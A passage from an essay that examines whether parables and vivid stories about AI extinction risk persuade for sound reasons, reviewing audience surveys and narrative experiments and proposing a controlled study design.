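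In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event based on the book, where Soares gave a short talk and answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

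The audience chose to attend, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates, but this only compares the hypothesis that people who changed their minds were more likely to move up than down with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to do either. The ratio isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a talk full of mistakes could have produced the same ratio if the audience had found it convincing.

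### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies compares an analogy about AI with a plain statement of the same argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the closest experiment, which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, or a news article that doesn't mention existential risk. But these texts differ in author, claims and evidence as well as style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of telling a story.

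A better experiment would start with one claim, such as that training an AI to behave well doesn't settle what it will want. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of these:

- a plain argument for the claim
- the same argument introduced by a parable
- the parable alone
- the argument introduced by an equally vivid parable with the opposite moral
- an unrelated text of similar length

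Researchers would also need versions in which the argument lacks an important premise. If the parable increased belief just as much in those versions, that would show that it persuades people whether or not the reasoning is sound. If people who read the parable were better at noticing the missing premise, the parable would be helping them understand the argument. The researchers should ask for probabilities, test whether people can name a relevant difference between the story and AI, and repeat the questions some weeks later.

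The effects would probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), the researchers would need almost 1,600 people in each group, or about 7,800 across all five. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, but testing the flawed versions as well would require more people.

### What persuasiveness is evidence of

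If a false parable would have persuaded a reader as easily as a true one, the reader's being persuaded is not evidence for or against the moral. It is therefore a mistake to reject or accept the case for AI risk because its supporters tell gripping stories.

The experiments give people a reason to check a vivid case more carefully than a dull one. Green and Brock's most absorbed readers noticed the fewest flaws, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky's students attributed their views to the statistics, although the metaphor had also influenced those views. People may be wrong about what convinced them, and are more likely to miss a mistake in a story that absorbs them.

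Marsh and Fazio's results suggest that resolving to be careful won't help readers much, and that checking each claim works better. With a parable, a reader could write down the premises without the story, as Bensinger did with evolution, and ask what supports each one. The reader could also check whether the opposite ending would be just as believable, as it is in Bensinger's story of the general.

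### Stories as a cure for neglect

Defenders of vivid stories can reply that most people start out biased in the other direction. People often ignore a danger that seems remote and abstract, even if they accept the argument that it is real. Suppose a woman would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if she thought about it carefully, but lives and votes as though it were zero. A story that makes the danger feel real could bring her behaviour closer to her considered view, even though it gives her no new evidence. This benefit differs from that of simplifying a subject for a popular book, because she may already understand the argument.

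Some evidence supports this reply. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built software that helps people write a story about their own lives under some possible future. They tested it with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and with 894 on a cyberattack against satellites. People who wrote their own stories felt closer to the issue than people who read an expert's story about the same topic, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect came mostly from fewer people feeling that the issue had very little to do with them, which is the change needed if the problem is neglect.

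Feeling closer to an issue didn't always change what people wanted done about it. Writing their own story raised people's support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but raised support for science funding by only 0.16. Those who wrote their own story were not reliably more supportive of science funding than people who had written about something unrelated.

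A story can also keep raising a reader's estimate of a risk after the reader has stopped neglecting it. If the Harvard event had mainly corrected neglect, the people with the lowest estimates should have been the most likely to raise them. But people's earlier estimates didn't reliably predict who changed their minds, and the audience's average estimate was already above 50% before the talk. A study of 89 people could easily miss a modest pattern, and someone can write 50% on a form without taking the danger seriously. Still, the study gives no sign that the talk moved people only as far as needed to correct their neglect.

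A story can also be about something unlikely. Ashkinaze and colleagues show how to set up their software using a scenario in which gravity stops working, and a person could presumably write a detailed, personal account of that too.

Reassuring stories benefit from the same effects. In the experiment on science funding, the expert's story, meant to increase support for science, was about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new treatment. An AI company could tell a similar story in which AI discovers the treatment, and most people would probably find the girl's recovery easier to imagine than a superintelligence. The company could also argue that its story draws attention to neglected people, since the patients whom faster research might save are as easy to overlook as the victims of a future catastrophe. Judging which group is more neglected requires knowing how likely AI is to save the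 first and to harm the second, and neither story provides evidence of that.
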